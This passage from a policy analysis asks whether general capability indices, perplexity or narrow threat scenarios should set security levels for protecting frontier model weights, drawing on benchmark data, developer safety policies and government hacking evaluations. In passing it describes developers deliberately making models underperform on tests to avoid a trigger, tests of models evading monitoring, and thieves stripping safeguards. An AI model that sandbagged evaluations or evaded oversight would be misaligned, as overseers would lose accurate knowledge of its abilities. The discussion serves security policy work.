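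For weight security, however, a lower bound has one advantage over an index. A thief might take a model after pretraining but before its developer has finished reinforcement learning, and then complete that stage. The unfinished model would score badly on most tests, but its loss would already show how capable a skilled thief could make it. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that later training can add a lot of capability. A sensible policy would therefore protect an unfinished model according to the score its developer expects for the final version.

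Kaplan would combine a capability score such as the ECI with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's publication and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. These positions are compatible, since Kaplan also supports sharing loss data, but his figures are a strong reason not to base a model's protection on perplexity alone.

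### Choosing the weights and the tests

An index has no correct set of weights. If Artificial Analysis gave coding and science 40 per cent each and knowledge work and general knowledge 10 per cent each, Mistral Large 4 would score 20 instead of 26. If it gave knowledge work 50 per cent, general knowledge 30 per cent, and coding and science 10 per cent each, the model would score 33. The firm has changed its own weights, cutting the general category from 25 to 18 per cent in June 2026 and restoring it to 25 in October.

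These choices are reasonable for a guide to buying AI services, but a government that steals a model may care far more about science and coding than office work. A regulator could weight the index to reflect those priorities, but it would first need to know how much each skill is worth to a rival state. Any average can also hide one dangerous skill among several mediocre ones, a main objection of critics who reject general triggers.

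The ECI's statistical model removes the need to weight the tests by hand, but somebody still has to choose them. If most of them involve mathematics and programming, the score will mainly reflect those skills, and a model that is unusually good at designing radar may get an ordinary score.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, or developers can train on very similar ones. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that this leads it to overestimate some models. A single test can noticeably change a model's index score. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, counts for 15 per cent of Artificial Analysis' index, so raising a model's score on it from 40 to 70 per cent adds 4.5 points to the total. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were only one point apart on the index.

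Developers now want high scores because customers look at them. A security trigger would give some developers a reason to want low scores. Keeping test questions secret helps against leaks, and Artificial Analysis already runs one of its tests on 657 private tasks. Secrecy helps much less against a developer who deliberately makes a model underperform, because the general format of the tests is public.

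### One model with several scores

Even an honest developer can have trouble determining a model's score, because the scale keeps changing. On 31 May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had 61 points and GPT-5.5 had 60, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, on which they scored 56 and 55. A policy that required SL4 at 60 points would have covered both models on 31 May and neither on 16 June, although their weights had not changed.

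Artificial Analysis released eight versions of its index between June and November, counting minor updates. In August it replaced some of the AI models that grade answers, and it reported that this change alone slightly raised scores. A law could specify one version of the index, but the tests in that version would soon become too easy. It could also use a model as the threshold instead of a number, for example by covering anything that scores at least as high as Opus 4.8 on the current version. That threshold would still work if the scale changed, but new tests that ranked models in a different order could change which ones it covers.

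Epoch AI's two fixed points make its scale more stable, but it recalculates the other scores as new results arrive. Anthropic's version of the index uses different tests and gives o3 a score of 149, while Epoch AI's published score is 147, so o3 would cross a threshold of 148 only on Anthropic's version. The online profile *Epoch AI* explains that most of Anthropic's tests are internal and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. An auditor would need the underlying results, but the reports Anthropic has published with new models since Claude Mythos Preview show its index only as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* therefore uses numbers extracted from that chart.

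Scores also depend on how testers run the model. The May ranking gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 at its highest reasoning setting, 59 at the next and 57 at medium, all with the same weights. When Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for programs in one coding test from 60 seconds to 300, some slow but correct answers stopped counting as failures. A thief with a large data centre can use the highest setting and ignore the time limits, so a security policy should use the best score that testers can get from the model.

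Public scores measure the service that customers use, which may differ from the weights alone. In June, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 60 points "with Opus 4.8 fallback", so that score covers a combination of two models. A thief would have only the stolen model and could remove its restrictions. For a security decision, testers should therefore measure the model by itself, without those restrictions.

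### Where on the scale protection should change

Even if everyone agreed on the tests, their weights and the settings, the policy would still need a threshold, and the scores don't show where to set it. The best ECI scores have risen steadily without a visible jump that might separate ordinary models from strategically important ones. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number". Perplexity has the same problem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

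Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into expected scores on particular tests. A regulator could use them to set the threshold at the ECI value where models typically solve half the problems on, say, a hacking test. The hacking test would then determine the threshold, so the regulator might as well give each model that test directly. Using the index instead would help mainly with planning, because a developer can forecast its next model's ECI before the model exists.

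A more natural reference point is the best model that anyone can download, which the AI Diffusion Rule used for its exemption. In June 2026 the best downloadable models scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index, 12 points behind Opus 4.8. Their score gives a floor for the trigger, but it doesn't show how far above that floor a model must be before SL3 is no longer enough.

The ECI can at least express the distance as time. Frontier scores rise 14 points a year, so a policy could require SL4 for any model more than seven points ahead of the best downloadable one, a lead of about six months. A minister could understand that rule and argue about whether six months is the right lead to protect. The rule would also depend on accurate scores for the downloadable models. If their developers had trained them on the tests, the lead would look smaller than it was, and a model worth stealing could stay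 at SL3.

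## The objection that uneven capabilities make general triggers too vague

Critics of general triggers think a model's abilities are so uneven that no measure of general capability can identify when a developer should strengthen its security. Two models can be equally far ahead of the best downloadable one on an overall score and still be worth very different amounts to a thief, because different abilities can produce the same score.

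### The jagged frontier

The idea dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied consultants using GPT-4. They found that whether AI could do a task had little to do with how hard people thought it was, according to the summary in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study, recalls in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that they named this pattern the "jagged frontier".

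Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives examples of uneven capabilities. In 2024 the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff, Claude passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss.

Those models are old, but Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, also gives reasons why the unevenness may last. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at business strategy. Some jobs depend on knowledge that is hard to give a model, such as which of a university's finance guidelines are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Others require physical work, or experience that people gain only by doing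 the job. In some settings, an opponent is trying to make the model fail. This is always a problem for an army, though rarely for a scientist, so a stolen model might be worth less to a defence ministry than its test scores suggest.

Toner does not expect slow progress. She thinks AI could eventually beat people at most things and still acquire its abilities in an order nobody predicted.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, also call capabilities jagged. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. They conclude that uneven capabilities and weak evaluation methods make AI hard to measure and predict.

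Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure the unevenness. They first express each test result as a distance from the human average, in human standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 13.20 on a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5:

(13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 ≈ 1.99

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tests. With only two tests, it is half the distance between them.

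| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is stronger and more even. Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method.

The jaggedness index would not work as a security trigger, because a model that is equally superhuman at everything would score zero even though no model would be more worth stealing. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping each result, for example at three standard deviations, so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. That is sensible for comparing models in general, but it would hide the kind of exceptional ability that a foreign government might want.

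### From uneven skills to vague rules

None of these writers discusses when to protect a model's weights. Two other works criticize general thresholds more directly, though they too were written for other purposes.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that no capability threshold has special significance. The explosion of the first atomic bomb showed its builders that they had succeeded, and its effects on the world were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have neither a clear moment of success nor immediate effects, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. They apply this argument to American export controls on chips, which they think can gain only a few months' lead in a process that takes decades.

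The paper says in a footnote that it does not analyse military AI, which is a large part of what a weight-security trigger is for. It also calls for early warning of AI that can repeatedly improve itself, since that might have sudden effects. It therefore rejects AGI as a threshold but leaves room for one based on a model's ability to do AI research.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is about what researchers should aim for. One problem it describes is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's generality to put off decisions about what it is for. It lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do and its ability to handle unfamiliar data. A policy that required SL4 for "highly general" models would have the same problem, because somebody would later have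 to choose among those meanings. The paper warns that developers end up making such choices themselves, and in weight security the developer would also be paying for the protection.

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how hard the choice can be. Some of its terms depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that the companies had agreed to define AGI as AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition would replace a judgement about generality with an accounting figure. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison (2026) concludes that the AGI clause probably no longer applies. The companies may have had purely commercial reasons for the change, so it is only weak evidence that general thresholds are unworkable.

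Applied to weight security, the critics' premise gives an argument in four steps:

1. A stolen model's value to a state depends on particular skills, such as finding software flaws or designing chips.
2. Those skills do not improve together.
3. So no point on a general scale marks where the value jumps.
4. A rule based on such a scale therefore can't show a security engineer what to build or when to build it.

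The first step is true of many models but not of a near-general one, whose value would come from modest help with a great many tasks. The second step is a matter of degree, and much of the dispute depends on how strongly skills are correlated.

The third step has good support. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen without a visible jump, but Bengio and colleagues note that specific abilities can appear suddenly even as overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and Morris and colleagues mention an argument that some only reflect how the tests are scored.

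The fourth step of the objection is overstated. RAND's security levels depend on the size of the attacker, and an engineer isolating a storage system needs to know who might attack it more than what the attacker would do with the model. Once a policy names SL4, RAND's list of controls supplies most of the detail. The objection applies much more strongly to the timing of protection and the choice between SL4 and SL5, because both depend on how badly a state wants the model.

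### Two models with the same average

Suppose that a policy scores models from 0 to 100 on five skills.

| Skill | Even model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 60 | 96 |
| Designing chips | 60 | 51 |
| Materials science | 60 | 51 |
| Intelligence analysis | 60 | 51 |
| Planning long projects | 60 | 51 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

Suppose two models both average 60, but one scores 60 on everything while the other is a specialist, excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at other work. No threshold on the average can separate them, since a policy that requires SL4 at 60 protects both and one that requires it at 70 protects neither. If the best downloadable model also scores 60 on everything, stealing the even model gives a thief nothing new, while the specialist could find unrepaired flaws. A state that stole the specialist could have its own engineers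 and analysts do the work at which the model is mediocre.

A highest-skill rule would require SL4 for any model that scores at least 90 on one of the skills. It would correctly require SL4 for the specialist and leave the even model at SL3. But it would wrongly leave a third model at SL3, one that scores 85 on all five skills. This model is far better than the even model at everything and might be worth more to a state than the specialist. It is also the closest of the three to the near-general model that these triggers are meant to cover.

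Testing more skills would catch more specialists but would also cause more false alarms. Suppose that each test has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly giving an ordinary model a score of 90 or more, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 per cent with five tests

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45 per cent with thirty tests

Someone also has to decide which skills count, because some would give no government a reason to steal a model. For example, AI Snake Oil points out that a model with internet access could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program.

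A policy could combine the two rules and require SL4 for any model that averages at least 80 or scores at least 90 on any listed skill. That would treat all three models correctly. The critics are right that an average alone is a bad trigger, but a policy might still need one because the single-skill rule would miss the model with five scores of 85.

### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to argued cases

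The critics' best practical evidence comes from Anthropic, which has spent three years trying to write capability thresholds in advance. Its first policy, in September 2023, specified how to test for them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

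In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. It gave the reason that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is close to the second step of the critics' argument.

In its current policy, from July 2026, Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and says a developer should instead make a strong argument that its models are safe, including from theft. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to this approach, since two companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

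These changes support the critics less than they first appear to, because a narrower trigger is not necessarily clearer. Anthropic's main example of an unclear threshold concerns a single skill. In February 2026 it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

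Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to uneven abilities. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not want to fall behind by adopting expensive safeguards alone. The old policy also gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have required costly measures or even a pause. Any fixed trigger creates that incentive, whether it covers one skill or many.

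Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think it is better to be honest about these limits than to make promises that the company won't keep. But they also note that Anthropic gave up its commitment to SL4, which is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and that its policy now specifies safeguards for only the next level of capability. Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if a model crosses its AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

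An argued case can account for an exceptional skill that an average would hide. But it works badly as a trigger, because a security team that needs two years to build SL4 has to know the requirement long before the model exists, when no one can yet write a convincing argument about it.

### How much one score reveals about the others

Defenders of general triggers can reply that, although abilities are uneven, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. This is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can give each model a single number that predicts its scores on tests it hasn't taken.

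How well general capability predicts a specific skill depends on which models are compared. Suppose, using invented figures, that skill at chip design has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability across all models. General capability then accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in chip design skill (0.9 squared), and other factors account for the remaining 19 per cent. Correlations like this look strongest when the comparison includes both very weak and very strong models.

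Now suppose that frontier models vary only a quarter as much in general capability as all models do. The part of the variation due to general capability shrinks by a factor of 16, from 81 to about 5, while the other 19 stays the same. Among frontier models, general capability therefore accounts for only

5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21 per cent

of the differences in chip design, and the correlation falls to about 0.46.

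A general score could distinguish this year's models from those of two years ago very well and still be a poor guide to which of today's leading models is best at designing chips. Such a score is good enough for planning when a company's future models will probably need SL4, but not for deciding that a particular model can safely stay at SL3.

Morris and colleagues make a related case for tracking the general level of a model's abilities, which they call its "floor". A complex attack, such as breaking into a network, takes several skills at once, including reasoning, programming and knowledge of the target. They argue that a rising floor makes dangerous peaks more likely, and that a model with a very low floor probably won't have much effect on the world even if it excels at mathematics. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis they have not tested. They add that a sudden peak could surprise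 anyone who tracked only the floor.

### Weaknesses that do not protect a model

Unevenness can also be a reason to protect a model earlier, because one outstanding skill may be enough to make it worth stealing. OpenAI's Astra model reached the highest level on the company's scale for cybersecurity, and that skill would interest an intelligence service even if the model were bad at other tasks, such as running a shop. A large intelligence service also has plenty of staff who can make up for many of a stolen model's weaknesses. Toner expects combinations of people and AI to remain useful for a long time, and Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems are more likely to work alongside people than to replace them.

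Some weaknesses also disappear quickly. Mollick notes that hard mathematics was "famously outside the frontier until recently". Google's score on ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles in Morris and colleagues' example, rose from 41 to 75 per cent in one generation of models.

Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a newer reasoning test. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every part of it, but frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. It scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so much of its remaining weakness came from the software around the model, which a competent thief could write.

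That gap took about eight months to close. A developer that needed two years to build SL4 and did not start until its models could do such tasks would have finished two years too late. Even one that started when the test came out in March would have been 16 months late.

Critics can fairly reply that a computer can check ARC-AGI-3 results, so it is the kind of task on which Toner expects fast progress. It is weak evidence about work whose success is hard to judge, such as designing useful AI evaluations, at which METR found the models still failing in November. Some gaps may last for years, but a developer can't reliably tell in advance which ones will. A model's current weaknesses are therefore a poor reason to delay protection that takes years to build.

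Toner also describes the view that automating AI research would close the remaining gaps, because AI could work on its own weaknesses. She isn't convinced, but accepts that it might be right. If it is, the case for a trigger based on AI research becomes much stronger.

### Separate triggers for separate dangers

Critics who want specific thresholds usually propose separate ones for hacking, biological weapons and similar dangers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes this approach furthest by starting from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. For each outcome, Meta works out scenarios that could lead to it and the abilities a model would need to contribute. The scenarios distinguish states from other attackers, and skilled attackers from unskilled ones. A model's risk level depends on whether it would contribute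 substantially to any scenario, and that level determines the security measures required before Meta can consider releasing the model.

A threat scenario specifies details that an index leaves out, such as who would use the model and what they would do with it, so an expert can judge whether the model would make a difference. Unlike a general score, a scenario also keeps the same meaning when someone adds a new test.

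Meta's approach still depends on judgement and on broader measures, which Meta in effect uses to decide when to apply narrower ones. Like Anthropic, Meta has no fixed set of evaluations and chooses them according to what a model can do. It compares each new model with similar ones and tests further if the model performs unexpectedly. Once a model programs well enough, for example, Meta would typically test whether it could help with cyberattacks.

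None of the three areas covers a rival state gaining a broad economic or military advantage. Meta is also investigating other outcomes, but it can't use them to set thresholds until it can measure them rigorously, and broad advantage is hard to measure that way.

Narrow triggers would cover part of this gap by accident. Security protects the whole file of weights, so if a model needs SL4 because of its hacking skills, its chip-design skills get the same protection. Since skills tend to rise together, a near-general model would probably cross a hacking threshold before it could do most other expert work. This helps only if the narrow trigger requires protection against states, and some do not. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. It recommends security roughly equal to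 SL4 only for models that could help create new kinds of weapon or automate research.

A model trained without dangerous knowledge of hacking and biology might be excellent at designing chips, planning supply lines and analysing intelligence without crossing any of the narrow thresholds.

Developers could extend Meta's method to such a model by writing scenarios in which a state gains an advantage, as well as scenarios of catastrophe. For example, a rival state might use stolen copies to design chips that it can't import. To test this, a developer could give one group of chip engineers the model and another group only the best downloadable model, then compare their designs. A few such scenarios, on chips, weapons, intelligence and AI research, would give auditors a far more definite standard than "near-general capability".

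Narrower triggers would still miss an advantage made up of many small gains. Suppose a stolen model saved a state 5 per cent of the skilled labour in each of 20 equally large fields. No single scenario would look serious, yet the total would equal the skilled workforce of one field. Only a broad measure would catch that model. This measure could be fairly rough and its threshold fairly high, because the narrower triggers would already cover specialist models.

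## Whether the measures track economic and military value

A broad measure is useful as a trigger only if higher-scoring models are also worth more to a thief. Nobody can test this directly by letting a rival state steal a model and measuring what it gained. The evidence on economic value comes from tests on paid work and studies of what people produce with AI, while the evidence on military value comes almost entirely from hacking and code-breaking.

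### Tests built on paid work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work that employers pay for. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared each model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in about 48 per cent of comparisons. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 did so in 83 per cent.

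The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The average project took a person about 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the best system passed on six projects, or 2.5 per cent.

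Models have improved a great deal since these results, but both tests measured models of the same generation on real paid work. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with the files a model needs, while many of the freelance projects require finished designs or video. If a policy had required SL4 once a model could do half of paid work as well as a professional, the best models in late 2025 would have fallen just short of that threshold on GDPval and far short of it on the freelance projects.

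The top GDPval scores are also close to the maximum. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. Their test covers 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, materials science and AI research, and the best model scored 12 per cent in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

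Their reason is commercial, but it applies even more strongly to theft. Real estate is a large part of GDP, but skill at selling houses would not lead an intelligence service to steal a model. GDPx is closer to what a rival state might want, though it includes quantitative trading and leaves out government, where most military planning and intelligence work takes place.

A high score on a general index doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work either. Hong found that six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index. This evidence comes from one small research organisation, and a model can be worth stealing even if it doesn't meet that standard.

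### More code, but not as many more products

Studies of people who work with AI show how much of its ability reaches the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers whose company had told them to double their output using AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But the doubling may overstate the gain in output, because developers can split one change into two and these developers had a target to meet.

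Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, also looked at what came out at the other end. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. On the highest figure for activity, each release now involves more than twice as much coding as before:

2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2

People still had to decide what to build, review the code and test the result, and AI had not sped up those steps as much. Some of the extra code may also have improved products without adding to their number, which a count of releases would not measure.

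A trigger based on activity, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes, would tend to overstate a model's value. Finished output, such as the number of software releases, is a better guide, but it rises later because companies need time to reorganise around a new tool. A security team that waited for releases to double might learn that a model was valuable long after somebody had stolen it. Activity is more useful for deciding when to start preparing, and output for checking later whether the preparation was necessary.

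The gap probably also depends on who steals the model. A missile programme has far more testing and approval between the code and the product than a software company does, so faster coding would help it less. A hacking unit has fewer such steps than a software company, because it needs no customers and quickly finds out whether its code works.

### Breaking into networks

Hacking is the military skill with the best public evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,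 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
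| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At the last of those prices, an intelligence service could attempt a thousand such networks at once for about $168,000 in model usage, which is less than the $1 million budget that RAND's definition of an SL3 attacker allows for one operation.

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a real target could be much harder. AISI also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking. This makes the test a poor guide to what customers can do, but it is appropriate for judging what a thief could do with a stolen model, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

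Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller difference between two of the same models on tests of whether they can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, a little over twice the 17 per cent solved by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. A state that mostly attacks ordinary companies would therefore gain something quite different from a state that wants to get into another government's best-protected systems.

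OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" model uses the second kind of target. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can produce working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported this rating for both Astra models.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's view that models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, without developers training them for it. If so, a model with a higher general score should usually be better at hacking, which gives some support to general measures.

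It is harder to tell from a general score how fast hacking skill is improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed the projections. Anyone who had matched a general score to a level of hacking skill in late 2025 would have needed to update that match within months.

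Real-world attacks lag behind what AI models can do in tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a rise since September, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers used was new. They relied largely on easily available attack software, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. A stolen frontier model would add little for attackers like these.

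States also benefit greatly from models they haven't stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently Russian state spies, that used Claude at every stage of its operations. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It used ordinary Claude models rather than Mythos or Fable, the company's strongest. Anthropic could at least disrupt the operation, which it could not have done if the group had been running a stolen copy.

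### Code-breaking and classified systems

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some of their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of these problems. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the companies had informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They are nonetheless moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

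The government appears to take this ability seriously. *The New York Times* reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

An ability like this would be very valuable to a spy agency because it could expose old messages as well as new ones. The NSA says that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and new encryption can't protect messages they have already stored. Both models were also unreleased when they found the weaknesses, so a policy triggered by public test scores would have left them at ordinary protection during the most important months.

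It is less clear how much of that value is in the weights. A thief could get the weaknesses themselves by copying the researchers' notes, which would be much smaller than the weights and perhaps less closely guarded. The stolen model might find other weaknesses, but only if the thief had computers to run it and mathematicians to direct it and check its work.

The most dramatic public claim about military value came from Senator Mark Warner, who told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, but Rudd was not there to confirm it. The official notice of the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from an industry association, two think tanks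 and the research institute AI Now.

Later accounts are more modest. According to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies, but this does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread Warner's remark, regretted quoting it without caveats. In Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he says that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

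Warner's statement is therefore weak evidence of what Mythos can do alone. The NSA's choices may be more informative. The agency had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks even after the government forced Anthropic to switch the model off for customers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift that order. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the models back, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right, a thief could have got much the same help elsewhere.

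### Logistics, planning and weapons

There is much less public evidence about the rest of what an army does. Researchers could compare officers who tackle a supply problem using a frontier model with officers who have only the best downloadable model, just as they could with chip engineers. In weapons development, it could take years to find out whether the group with the frontier model had designed a better weapon. A defence ministry that ran such experiments would have good reasons to keep the results secret.

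Anthropic lists conventional weapons development among the seven kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a user, probably connected with the Chinese army, who asked a model to analyse footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras. These cases show that people in weapons development and surveillance want to use AI, but not how much it improved their work.

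*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says that people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset. That view may be correct, but the current evidence for it comes from hacking and cryptography. AI is unusually well suited to both because a computer can check whether an attack or a proof works. A general capability score could track hacking skill closely and still be a poor predictor of how well a model would plan an amphibious landing.

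### Whether the country matters more than the model

Some sceptics think a better model would not give a state much advantage even if it did all this work well. Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues from past industrial revolutions that countries gain more by spreading a general technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of AGI as a milestone, expect AI to take decades to spread. On this view, a state's factories, trained staff and data centres matter far more than which model it runs.

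Suppose, for example, that AI makes its users 50 per cent more productive and a tenth of a country's workers use it, so output rises by 5 per cent. A stolen model that raised users' productivity gain to 60 per cent would bring the total gain to 6 per cent, while persuading another tenth of the workforce to use the old model would bring it to 10 per cent.

The main reply is that some of the most valuable work needs very few users. A model that can do research could work for a single institute with a large data centre, and others could then use its discoveries without having the model. An intelligence agency can use a weakness in a cipher as soon as it has intercepted messages to read. Rivals already use American models for this kind of research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help research model architectures and to build training environments for its own AI.

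The sceptics' case is strong for growth across a whole economy or for the supply system of a large army, where a few more points on an index would change little. It is much weaker for hacking, code-breaking and AI research, where a few hundred people with enough chips could put a model to use. Advantage in any of these areas depends on computing power.

### What the thief could get anyway

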